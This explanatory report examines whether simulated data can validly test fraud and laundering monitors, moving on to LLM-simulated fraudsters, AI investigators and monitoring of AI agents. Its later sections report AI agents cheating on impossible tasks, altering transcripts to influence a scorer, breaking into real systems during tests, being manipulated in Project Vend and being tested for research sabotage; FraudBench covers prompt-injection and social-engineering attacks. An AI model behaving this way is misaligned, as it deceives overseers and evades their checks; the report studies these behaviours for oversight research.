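Adding real information to simulated data does not make a test realistic if the labels are still simulated. In *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic Data*, Chung, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a graph network on 523,877 transactions that JPMorgan had simulated, 20% of them labelled as bad. They then trained it again after adding four public statistics about each country: its money-laundering risk, digital development, perceived corruption and GDP per person.

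| | Simulated data only | With country statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.9% | 83.4% |
| F1 | 0.078 | 0.594 |
| AUC | 0.436 | 0.746 |

The first column is a very low starting point. A monitor that called every transaction good would have been right 80% of the time, and an AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing. The second column shows a real improvement on the simulated data, but it is doubtful that the statistics made the monitor better at finding laundering. The data cover 16 countries, and every account in a country gets the same four numbers, so the numbers add no information about an account beyond its country. If JPMorgan's simulator happened to put more bad transactions in some countries than in others, the graph network could have used the four numbers just to identify each country.

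Chung and colleagues could check whether the real-world meaning of the country statistics matters by shuffling them among the countries, so that Denmark might get another country's corruption score. If the graph network did just as well, the meaning did not matter. They conclude that banks can significantly improve detection by training on such hybrid data, but supporting that conclusion would require a test on a bank's own cases.

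### A bank's past records

SynthAML is the best evidence on whether results from synthetic data hold on real data, because Jensen and colleagues had both the synthetic data and the real data it was based on. The real data consisted of 20,000 alerts about private customers at the bank Spar Nord in 2020 and 2021, each with up to a year of the customer's earlier transactions. The task was to predict whether the bank's staff had reported an alert to the authorities or dismissed it.

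The researchers divided transactions into eight groups by direction (in or out) and method (card, cash, wire or international transfer). For each group they calculated seven figures, such as the number of transactions and the average amount, giving 56 per alert. They trained six standard models on alerts from 2020 and tested them on alerts from 2021, mostly with the software's default settings, and repeated each run ten times. They did this with synthetic data, with real data, and with synthetic data for training and real data for testing. The table gives the average AUC in per cent, so guessing would score 50.

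| Model | Trained and tested on synthetic data | Trained on synthetic, tested on real | Trained and tested on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 52.0 | 52.3 | 56.4 |
| Support vector machine | 56.3 | 54.9 | 67.6 |
| Neural network | 57.3 | 58.4 | 66.5 |
| Random forest | 62.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 |
| LightGBM | 63.7 | 63.1 | 75.6 |
| Logistic regression | 64.1 | 64.5 | 74.8 |

The models rank in the same order in the first two columns, which Jensen and colleagues take as an indication that performance on SynthAML transfers to the real world. The order of the neural network and the random forest in the second column is uncertain, because the neural network's score varied by several points between runs.

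A bank choosing a model would care more about the first and last columns, since it would train the model on its own data. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, 12 come in the same order in both columns. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.77,

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two columns. With only six models, a random order would agree at least this well about 5% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive and no more.

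The ranking from synthetic data was useful in practice. Spar Nord would have used it to choose logistic regression, which scores 74.8 on real data, only 0.8 below the best model and 5.5 above the average of the six. The ranking placed the three good models above the three poor ones, and its only errors were in the order within those groups.

The scores carried over less well. When trained on synthetic data instead of real data, LightGBM scored 12.5 points lower and the random forest 16 points lower. The synthetic test also greatly underestimated what the bank could achieve with its own records, by about 12 points for LightGBM. Earlier sections described simulations that made monitors look too good, often because of artefacts. Here the generator lost some of the real differences between reported and dismissed alerts, and the simulated scores were too low. Researchers therefore can't correct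 for the gap by assuming that simulated scores are always too high.

The test was also easier than it looks. Jensen and colleagues fitted the generator to alerts from both years, so the synthetic training data already reflected the real 2021 alerts used to test the models. They acknowledge this and say they aimed to compare performance on synthetic and real data, not to predict outcomes. They also adjusted the synthetic amounts so that averages and variances approximately matched the real ones, separately for reported and dismissed alerts (with some noise in the outcomes to protect confidentiality). Averages and standard deviations were among the 56 figures the models used. A simulator built without access to the bank's alerts would have neither advantage.

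SynthAML comes from a statistical generator, so it also has no simulated offenders or ground truth, and it leaves out customers who never set off an alert. The results are therefore evidence that synthetic data can help a bank choose a model for sorting its alerts. They don't show whether AMLSim or AMLworld would rank monitors correctly on launderers the bank has never noticed.

Network security provides some evidence that rankings from simulation hold in real use. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real network traffic into their simulated traffic, the five serious systems found far fewer attacks but ranked in the same order. Their one-byte detector, which had beaten three of the five on simulated traffic, did not keep its rank. Rankings from simulation are most likely to hold among monitors that rely on similar clues.

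### Setting thresholds with PaySim

PaySim's developers make the stronger claim that banks can use simulated data to set their controls. *Analysis of fraud controls using the PaySim financial simulator* tested threshold-based controls for a mobile-money service and concluded that simulated data can be "as prudent as the original dataset" for choosing the best settings. An earlier work on a simulated shop, *On the Simulation of Financial Transactions for Fraud Detection Research*, found, as a preliminary result, that simple thresholds can keep fraud losses at a set level.

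A simulation's results can hold in real use for honest payments but not for fraud. Suppose a control blocks every payment above a threshold. The share of honest payments it blocks depends only on their size, which PaySim takes from summaries of real data. The share of fraud it blocks depends on how much fraudsters take, and the researchers chose those amounts themselves. If simulated fraudsters always take more than 1,000 and real ones usually take 900, a threshold of 1,000 will look perfect in the simulation but stop very little fraud in reality. The simulation's estimate of the share of honest payments blocked may still be quite accurate.

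In *Advantages of the PaySim Simulator for Improving Financial Fraud Controls*, Lopez-Rojas and Barneaud (2019) argue that simulated data has an advantage over real data for tuning fraud controls, because a bank doesn't know about its hidden fraud and so lacks the information it needs. But knowing about all the fraud in a simulation does not reveal the hidden fraud in a real bank. Simudyne, which sells simulation software, sponsored the work.

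### Live use

None of these studies tested a simulator-tuned monitor live in a bank. Banks seldom publish details of their monitoring, so one may have run such a test privately. BIS left tests on real data out of the first phase of its Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*. In July 2025, the project's web page described real-world trials as essential and listed them among the aims of the second phase.

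The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, has prepared better material for such work. Its *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* describes a synthetic dataset that the regulator and partners, including the Alan Turing Institute, created from real UK retail banking data. They then added laundering scenarios seen in financial markets. Anyone who holds the original records could check whether a monitor raises as many false alerts on them as on the synthetic version, but could not check recall this way, because the added schemes have no counterparts in the originals.

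A bank could run a modest live test without putting customers at risk. It would rank several monitors in a simulator, then let them score real transactions for some months without acting on the results. Investigators would review the top cases from each monitor without knowing which one had picked them, and a random sample of the remaining cases would give a rough check on what all the monitors had missed. The bank could then see whether the simulator's ranking holds on real transactions and measure precision among the flagged cases.

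Such a test could not show how launderers respond, because the new monitors would not yet be blocking anyone. The bank could measure that response only by switching a control on for some customers or branches and leaving it off for others, as in the customs reform that Yang studied. But Yang was not testing a simulator's prediction, so the study is not evidence that a simulator would have predicted the importers' response correctly.

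### Anti-poaching patrols

Researchers who study poaching have gone further in testing models of offenders in the field. Rangers can patrol only a small part of a large park, and poachers can choose where to set their snares. A common model of that choice, called subjective utility quantal response, gives the probability that a poacher picks area i as

qᵢ = exp(w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w₁xⱼ + w₂Rⱼ + w₃Pⱼ).

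Here xᵢ is the chance that rangers patrol area i, Rᵢ is the reward (such as more animals), and Pᵢ is the penalty for being caught. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ describe how much poachers care about each. Researchers estimated such weights from computer games in which volunteers played poachers.

The weight w₁ determines how the simulated poachers respond to patrols. Suppose two areas are equally attractive, but rangers patrol one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6. If w₁ is −5, 88% of poachers choose the less patrolled area. If w₁ is −1, only 60% do. A park that used the wrong value would badly misjudge how many poachers would move if it changed its patrols.

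*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 models on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. The paper's own model, a collection of decision trees, predicted poaching better than quantal-response models. Rangers then tested it for a month and found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that poachers had not yet set.

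A month of patrols in places that a model recommends cannot show how much rangers would have found elsewhere. *Taking It for a Test Drive* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes a controlled experiment with a related model. Over five months, rangers patrolled more than 450 square kilometres, including areas where the model predicted a lot of snaring and areas where it predicted little. They found more snares and snared animals where the model predicted a lot. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu and colleagues, 2020) later reported encouraging field tests in another Ugandan park and in a Cambodian wildlife sanctuary.

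This evidence is much stronger than any available for laundering, but it supports models trained on field records. The behavioural model developed from laboratory games did worse when Kar and colleagues compared it with real data. The park's records also have a familiar weakness, because rangers record only the snares they see in the places they visit. Sending rangers to areas the model classified as safe helped check some of the cases that would otherwise have gone unlabelled.

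The trials also tested where poachers would be, but not how they would respond to new patrols. If rangers have never changed how often they patrol each area, the records cannot show whether poachers avoid a place because of the rangers or because it has few animals, and very different values of w₁ will fit the records equally well. To estimate w₁ in the field, rangers would have to increase patrols in randomly chosen areas. They would also have to search the neighbouring areas, because otherwise poachers who had moved a few kilometres away would seem to have given up.

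## Language models as simulated fraudsters, customers and investigators

Most simulated offenders in earlier sections can choose only from actions that a programmer listed, and few can hold a conversation. This is a serious gap, because many frauds consist of persuading a victim or bank employee to do something. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to play simulated people.

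At each step, the program sends the model a prompt that describes who the simulated person is, what has happened so far and which actions are available. The model writes a reply, and the program turns it into a message or an action and adds the result to the next prompt. A simulated caller whom the bank turns down can rephrase the request, plead or try something else, even if nobody scripted those responses.

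A drawback of using language models is that researchers have less control over the simulation. A researcher who wants PaySim's customers to withdraw cash more often can raise a probability. With a language model, the researcher has to reword the prompt and run the simulation to see the effect, because the customers' habits come from the text the model learned from and its later training as a helpful assistant.

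### Truman's customers and launderers

In *Truman*, Kute, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate both a bank's customers and the launderers among them. Their program first creates a personal profile, with details such as age, profession and address. It then adds details a bank would record, such as a risk status, and opens a savings account. Finally, the model plays the customer and writes the account's monthly transactions.

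One agent, the facilitator, picks a laundering typology, drafts the payments and chooses which customers will take part. Agents playing those customers accept the plan or object to it, and a broker agent revises it until they all agree. The broker then inserts the payments into the bank's records. No monitor takes part, so the launderers respond to one another but not to detection.

The sample dataset has 50 customers, 33,041 legitimate transactions and 648 laundering transactions. About 1 in 52 transactions is therefore laundering, compared with 1 in 807 in AMLworld's high-crime data. The sample also has 90 laundering schemes, ten for each of nine typologies. If each scheme involves at least three of the bank's customers, the 50 customers average more than five schemes each, so either most of them launder money or a few do so constantly. Testing on this sample would therefore show little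 about how well rare launderers can be found.

Kute and colleagues report several faults that rule-based simulators don't have. The model preferred amounts that were multiples of five or ten, even when the examples in its prompt were not. Real customers also like round sums, but interest payments, which make up 10% of the sample's transactions, aren't round. The model also produced biased data when told to randomise, and it occasionally invented invalid values. If too many agents objected to a plan, the broker could not combine their feedback into a complex typology such as a stack. The researchers corrected some of these faults with fixed rules and chose random attributes themselves before giving them to the model.

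Kute and colleagues also write that experts confirmed the data's quality and suitability for research, but they do not report how many experts took part, what the experts examined or how they scored it. This is weak evidence even by the standards of face validation. The statistical evidence is no stronger. The amounts roughly follow a power law, which they say matches the real world, but the work they cite is about fluctuations in financial markets, not payments from savings accounts.

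### FraudBench's simulated bank

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) uses a language model to play a fraudster who talks to a bank, which rules do badly. The AI customer-service agent under test has to act as a monitor, by recognising the fraud, and as the rest of an oversight control, by refusing the request or passing it to a human.

The simulated bank has 125 customers and 126 accounts, with cards, past transactions, disputes and records of identity checks. The agent has 17 tools. Some only look up information, while others change contact details, freeze or unfreeze cards, change PINs, transfer money or hand the case to a human. To verify a caller's identity, the agent checks two of four personal details and logs the result. It can search the bank's policies, which are spread over 698 internal documents. The agent can also give the caller access to certain tools, so one mistake can let a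 fraudster do more.

Pai and Xian wrote 150 scenarios by hand, used 107 in their published tests, and kept the other 43 for later. Each scenario gives the caller an identity, a goal, ways to apply pressure, and a list of what the caller does and doesn't know. The caller can't look anything up in the bank's database and learns a protected detail only if the agent reveals it.

The researchers took some precautions against simulator artefacts. In early versions, some account names gave away the answer by identifying the account as a victim's or a mule's, so the researchers had a language model replace them with neutral names. They also checked by hand that the simulated caller carried out each attack, since the agent might otherwise pass only because the caller had stalled.

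The choice of caller model matters for the same reason. Pai and Xian used GPT-5.4 Nano because models with stronger safety training, such as Claude Fable 5, often refused to play a fraudster. Had they used one of those models, the test would have counted its refusals as successes for the bank.

### How FraudBench's caller adapts

If the agent turns down one request, the caller changes approach, as the scenario directs. In ten of the scenarios, the caller first fails a check or admits something disqualifying, then makes a request that the agent could grant to someone with a clean history. For example, customers may normally move money between their own accounts, but not after admitting that the money belongs to someone else. Another 17 scenarios, called chains, extend this over more steps, and an agent that considers only the latest message will fail them.

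FraudBench's caller adapts in a limited way, but it is closer to a scripted adversary than a fully adaptive one. The model improvises the caller's words, but Pai and Xian wrote the plan, including the change of approach. The caller also carries no lessons from one conversation to the next, unlike the simulated spoofers and tax schemes described earlier, which changed over many rounds.

### How FraudBench scores harm

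Each scenario has about three requirements, 334 in total. A second copy of GPT-5.4 Nano reads the transcript and judges whether the agent met them. The agent passes only if it met all of them, and refusing is often not enough. It may also have to recognise the warning sign, reveal no protected information, give the correct reason when it hands the case to a human, and log important actions.

A failure therefore doesn't always mean the fraudster got anything. An agent that met each of three requirements 85% of the time, independently, would pass only 61% of scenarios, even if most of its failures were missing log entries or wrong reasons. FraudBench records an amount at risk for each scenario but doesn't use it in the score.

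The judge can also wrongly pass an agent that did something harmful before it refused. Pai and Xian plan to have ordinary code check the tool calls, disclosures and account changes first, so that the language model judges only what remains. The published results don't include these checks, so they leave out some of the best ground truth available, since the simulated bank records every action.

### FraudBench's results

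The table shows how many scenarios each agent passed, out of nine for each mechanism and 17 for the chains.

| Mechanism | What the agent should do | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment scam | Protect a real customer whom someone has tricked into paying | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Account takeover | Keep a thief from gaining control of an account | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
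| Card fraud | Keep freezes, locks and PIN rules in force | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Data theft | Disclose information only to people entitled to it | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| First-party fraud | Notice when a customer's own claim is false | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | Ignore instructions planted in messages or records | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Money mule | Refuse to move money for launderers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
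| Phishing | Require more than stolen personal details for risky actions | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Social engineering | Resist false authority, urgency and sympathy | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Synthetic identity | Apply the eligibility rules to invented customers | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Chains | Remember earlier warning signs | 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| All 107 scenarios | | 64.5% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 49.5% |

Money mules were by far the hardest mechanism, with 5 passes in 36 attempts. Pai and Xian name first-party fraud as the other common weakness, but the agents did slightly worse on payment scams (14 passes, against 16 for first-party fraud). In both payment scams and mule cases, the caller can be the real account holder, so checking their identity doesn't help, and the agent has to work out what the payment is for.

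The overall ranking is uncertain. With 107 scenarios and one attempt at each, the margin of error for each percentage is about nine points either way, so only the gap between the best and worst agents is clearly larger than chance would explain. The four agents also don't include the strongest models of 2026.

Pai and Xian plan to repeat each scenario four times, which matters because a fraudster may be able to call again after a failed attempt. Gemini 3.6 Flash could pass all four attempts in anywhere from 17% of scenarios, if every attempt has the same 64.5% chance of passing, to 64.5%, if it always passes the same scenarios.

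Pai and Xian have not yet compared different defences, such as requiring a second agent's approval, but they tested two ways of giving the agent the bank's policies. In the main test, searches returned the relevant documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them itself, its score fell to 51.0%. They attribute the drop to poor searching, which is plausible, but chance or the larger set of search tools may also have contributed. The agent passed 16 fewer times, excluding three failed runs, and only 21 scenarios have a list of relevant documents. To explain the whole drop, poor searching would have to account for failures in most of those 21.

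FraudBench's biggest omission is honest customers. It measures something like recall, but it has no legitimate requests, so it can't measure how often the agent refuses them by mistake. Pai and Xian acknowledge this and plan to add matching legitimate customers. Until then, a bank can't tell whether an agent with a higher score is better at recognising fraud or just refuses more requests of every kind.

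### AI agents as investigators

Language models can also do the work that bank staff do after an alert. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma gave an investigating agent 60 difficult PaySim transactions, which a classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8. Half were fraudulent. The agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the main reasons for that score, the accounts' other dealings, and the most similar known cases of fraud and honest activity. It then had to give a verdict with written reasons.

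The agent was right in 39 cases (65.0%). A rule that called a transaction fraudulent when the classifier's score was at least 0.5 was right in 43 (71.7%). The agent overruled the classifier eight times and was wrong in six of them, each time with a coherent explanation. In one case, it described the classifier's score of 0.677 as the strongest evidence, but decided that a fraudulent transaction was honest because the most similar honest case was closer than the most similar fraud.

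With only eight disagreements, the result could be due to chance. If the agent's changes were equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. The direction of the changes is more informative, because all eight times the agent changed "fraud" to "not fraud" and gave the same kind of reason. Sharma's search tool kept separate collections of fraudulent and honest examples. If the honest collection was larger, its nearest example would tend to be closer to any transaction, and the agent would have been treating a property of the tool as evidence about the transaction.

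The balanced sample also affects how well the agent appears to perform. In PaySim's full test data, only about 0.18% of the transactions with intermediate scores are fraudulent. An agent that tended to answer "not fraud" would be right about nearly all of them and could beat the classifier on accuracy while missing more fraud.

Sharma points out that the agent had no independent evidence, since all its tools drew on the same data and classifier. He or she suggests using such agents to gather and document evidence for a human. The agent could have referred cases to a human but never did, so Sharma tried a rule that sent a case to a human if the agent disagreed with a fairly confident classifier. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong on both. But Sharma devised the rule after seeing those cases, and even without them the agent's accuracy was 67.2%, below the classifier's.

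### LEGION's simulated companies

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tests AI investigators on computer intrusions, where the evidence is spread over far more records. Its simulated companies are mostly rule-based. Employees log in, open files and send emails according to statistical patterns that depend on their jobs and the time of day. A language model wrote only the content of the emails and the descriptions of the files, before the simulation began. The program then inserts attacks from 74 scenarios that a security expert designed, along with innocent events that look suspicious, such as late-night work and logins from abroad.

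The investigator receives a short alert and has to find out what happened. Amouyal and colleagues set up GPT-5.5 in five ways, including as a single agent and as a team of specialists, and allowed up to 20 calls to the model. The smaller company had over 300 employees and 600,000 recorded events, and the larger had more than two million events.

The investigators retrieved 89–97% of the events in an attack. In their reports, they named 82–88% of the internet addresses and other identifiers that the attacker had used, but only 61–72% of the identifiers they named belonged to the attack. They had the most trouble with slow attacks and with employees who stole data they were allowed to access. In one scenario of that kind, their reports contained 52–72% of the expected conclusions, compared with 91–96% overall.

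Every LEGION investigation starts from a real attack, so the investigators never have to decide whether an alert is false, as a bank's staff do most of the time. Precision therefore means something different in LEGION than it does for a bank's alerts, and an AI investigator could do well on LEGION and still report large numbers of innocent customers.

Tripling the number of suspicious-looking innocent events reduced precision only from 0.69 to 0.67, and Amouyal and colleagues conclude that more noise hardly affects the investigators. But the program allows each employee at most three such events of each kind in any period, which may have limited the increase in noise. The events may also be easy to dismiss.

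The language model wrote five conversations for each department and 24 others, while the attack emails came from the expert's scenarios. If the two sets of emails differ in style, an investigator could recognise an attack by its wording. Researchers could check for this artefact by training a simple classifier on only the text of the emails.

Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that simulating a real company one-to-one is nearly impossible without its actual logs, and that cost limited how many companies and models they could test. They argue that their simulation can still produce interesting conclusions. The conclusion that the AI investigators did better than a fixed sequence of searches seems fairly safe, since both worked on the same records. They also write that the agents fail in different ways from humans, but their comparison with human investigators was still under way, so the evidence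 for this is incomplete.

### Validating populations driven by language models

People easily mistake fluent conversation for realistic behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted to imitate human behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking people, or in some cases another language model, whether the agents seemed believable. None included an adequate sensitivity analysis, and most drew their conclusions from a single run.

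Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make validation harder, for three reasons:

- Nobody can trace why a model produced a particular action, and the same prompt can produce a different action next time.
- Models tend to represent social groups by stereotypes, and they may reproduce events they have read about when the simulation is supposed to generate them.
- Models make things up, so an agent may "remember" something that never happened to it.

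Comparing a simulation with real data is also not enough if researchers compare the wrong thing. In social media studies, for example, researchers who want to know how a platform's algorithm affects its users often check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, but the algorithm's effect depends more on when and how users react to one another. Similarly, a simulated launderer may sound like a criminal but move money in a way that no real criminal would.

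Lack of variety is a particular problem for testing monitors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a critical review which found that language-model agents drift towards an "average persona". If the simulated customers are all close to average, a monitor will raise fewer false alerts in the simulation than it would with real customers.

Some researchers have responded to these criticisms. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds checks that its agents behave coherently, and cites work in favour of hybrid models, in which rules determine some behaviour and a language model determines the rest. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes AgentSociety, a platform whose developers compare its simulated population with large surveys of real people's attitudes. Such surveys exist for political opinions, but there is no equivalent for launderers. Larooij and Törnberg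 themselves see some promise in generative simulations, which can include the stories people tell one another, as older models do not. Scams depend on stories, so language models may be more useful for simulating scams than the layering of money.

### Simulated and human users of the same agents

The most direct check is to give people and simulated people the same task. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with τ-bench, an earlier benchmark in the same family as the ones FraudBench builds on. In τ-bench, a language model normally plays airline and shop customers, and an AI agent helps them. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same AI agent throughout.

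The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at once, and rarely got angry when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages.

To measure such differences, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's figure M with the human figure H for each habit:

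similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

The score is 100 if the two values are equal. For short messages, it is 100 × 2 × 1 / (1 + 29), or about 7. The overall index averages the scores for four groups of such habits with two others, one for how often the agent succeeds and one for how users rate it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

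But a simulator can differ from people in style and still produce similar results. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its rate with people. The average gap for GPT-4o was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-4o may therefore be an adequate simulated customer for measuring success on these tasks, but it would be a poor one for testing a monitor that checks messages for signs of anger or evasion.

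Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested the agent on 18 of the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five runs with simulated users to those it had completed in all five. Its overall success rate with simulated users was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% it achieved with American users. But at individual levels the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points, because simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and some moderate ones too easy.

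Part of this gap probably comes from how they chose the tasks. An agent with a 30% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so the agent probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance in the simulated runs. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by averaging over all their simulators to judge each task's difficulty.

The differences between groups of people are harder to attribute to the tasks, because everyone drew from the same set. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and human users was also larger for the second group (20.3 points against 11.7). A bank that tested its AI agent only on simulated customers could miss that the agent serves some real customers much worse.

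Across all 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the user. Seshadri and colleagues found that instructing simulated users to be less polite reduced the mismatch for some groups. Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their own findings, which made some habits more human but lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

Zhou and colleagues still defend simulated users as fast, repeatable and good for broad comparisons. They recommend testing agents widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents still rank in the same order. The advice is sensible, but neither study tests it, because both set out to compare kinds of user rather than a range of agents. It also works better for customers than for fraudsters, since researchers can hire people to return shoes but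 can't easily recruit a representative sample of fraudsters.

Another benchmark, *UserProxyBench* (2026), scores simulated users on whether they stick to their assigned task and does not measure realism. Similarly, Pai and Xian's manual check of FraudBench's caller provides evidence that the caller carried out the attack, but not that a real fraudster would have done it that way.

### Vending-Bench and Project Vend

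People can also behave in ways that a simulation's designers would not think to include. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, built Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) then put a model in charge of a real shop, which began as a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system.

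The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused requests for harmful substances, but Anthropic reports that employees talked it into numerous discount codes and some free goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money overall. When an employee told the agent that nearly all its customers were getting the 25% staff discount, it said it would stop offering discount codes, but it began offering them again within days.

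Manipulation did not cause all of the losses. The agent also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests, and thought better instructions and tools would fix many of the problems.

The second phase partly supports this. Anthropic used newer models, showed the shopkeeper agent what each item had cost, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

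Customers still found new ways to take advantage of the agent. One persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name for the chief executive. After further suggestions, the agent announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business, and the project's staff had to step in. Anthropic concluded that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far" in predicting how agents will behave in the real world.

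The contrast is informal, because Anthropic did not compare the simulated and real shops on a common scale. The real shop's customers were also unusual, because they were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the agent. That made them useful for learning how an agent copes with manipulation. But the improvement in the second phase can't be credited to any one change, because Anthropic made several at once and the employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts. To keep testing the shop, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions, and the reporters found their own ways to get things for free.

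## What changes when the monitored population consists of AI agents

In Project Vend, people tried to exploit an AI agent, whereas a developer testing a monitor worries that the agent itself will misbehave. Replacing the launderers with AI agents makes some parts of a simulation easier to get right and others harder.

### Launderers and AI agents compared

| | Launderers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
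| Who they are | Different people, sometimes working together | Often many copies of one model |
| Goal | Money they can spend | In most known incidents, finishing an assigned task |
| Knowledge of the monitor | What they infer from closed accounts or learn from insiders | What they infer from their instructions, surroundings and training |
| Attempts | Few, each with a risk of arrest | As many as the developer runs |
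| What the records contain | Payments and customer details | Actions, outputs and often written reasoning |

The difference in goals affects where misconduct occurs. A launderer starts with illicit money, but an AI agent may start with a legitimate task and break the rules to finish it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible. UK AISI reports that the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. So the base rate of misconduct probably depends on how many tasks the agents can't complete by permitted means. A simulated workplace in which every task has a solution could make agents look better behaved than they would be in a real one.

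Agents can also be wrong about the monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and did extensive research on how to alter them. The scorer did not read the transcripts, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the independent evaluator METR. They found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. A simulation that gives agents correct information about the monitor would not have produced this behaviour.

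An agent doesn't risk arrest, and a developer can run it thousands of times. But it usually starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so, unlike a launderer, it can't learn from failure unless something carries the lesson over, as training may. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They call their evidence for this indirect because they had no access to the training process. If they are right, a model could be well adapted to its training before the monitor first observes it.

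Developers monitoring AI agents have much richer records than banks, which see a customer's payments but not what the customer was thinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

Even rich records are not ground truth, because someone has to find the misconduct in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found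 the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a Claude model reviewing a transcript may overlook the same things that another Claude model overlooked while acting.

### Testing the model that will be deployed

Developers can put the actual model in the simulation, which is a great advantage over finance. AMLworld relies on invented launderer behavior because nobody can place a real launderer in it. A developer can give the model a blocked task or a password it could misuse and see how it responds before anyone deploys it.

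UK AISI has simulated how models might behave inside an AI company that uses them for safety research. With Anthropic, it tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with two other models, to see whether they would sabotage the research. Such sabotage could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

The rest of the simulation is still invented. Its designers decide what the files contain, how colleagues reply and what happens when the agent runs a command. They may also test a version of the model that differs from the released one, or give it different instructions and tools. The validity of the test therefore depends on how realistic the surroundings are, rather than the offenders. This is still an improvement, because a developer can compare simulated files and tools with the real ones, whereas a bank can't compare simulated launderers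 with those it never caught.

### Ordered and unprompted misconduct

To test an oversight monitor, developers can instruct a model to act as an adversary and do something harmful alongside its normal work. They then count how many of its attempts the monitor flags. This estimates the monitor's recall, but not how often the model would misbehave without being told to.

To find out how often a model breaks the rules, developers give it an ordinary task and an opportunity to break them, then count the violations. If misconduct is rare, this test produces too few cases to measure the monitor's recall. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs on average, developers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one case.

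A developer who wants to know how much misconduct will go unnoticed needs both figures. If N is the number of runs, u the rate of unprompted misconduct and R the monitor's recall, the expected number of missed offences is

M = N × u × (1 − R).

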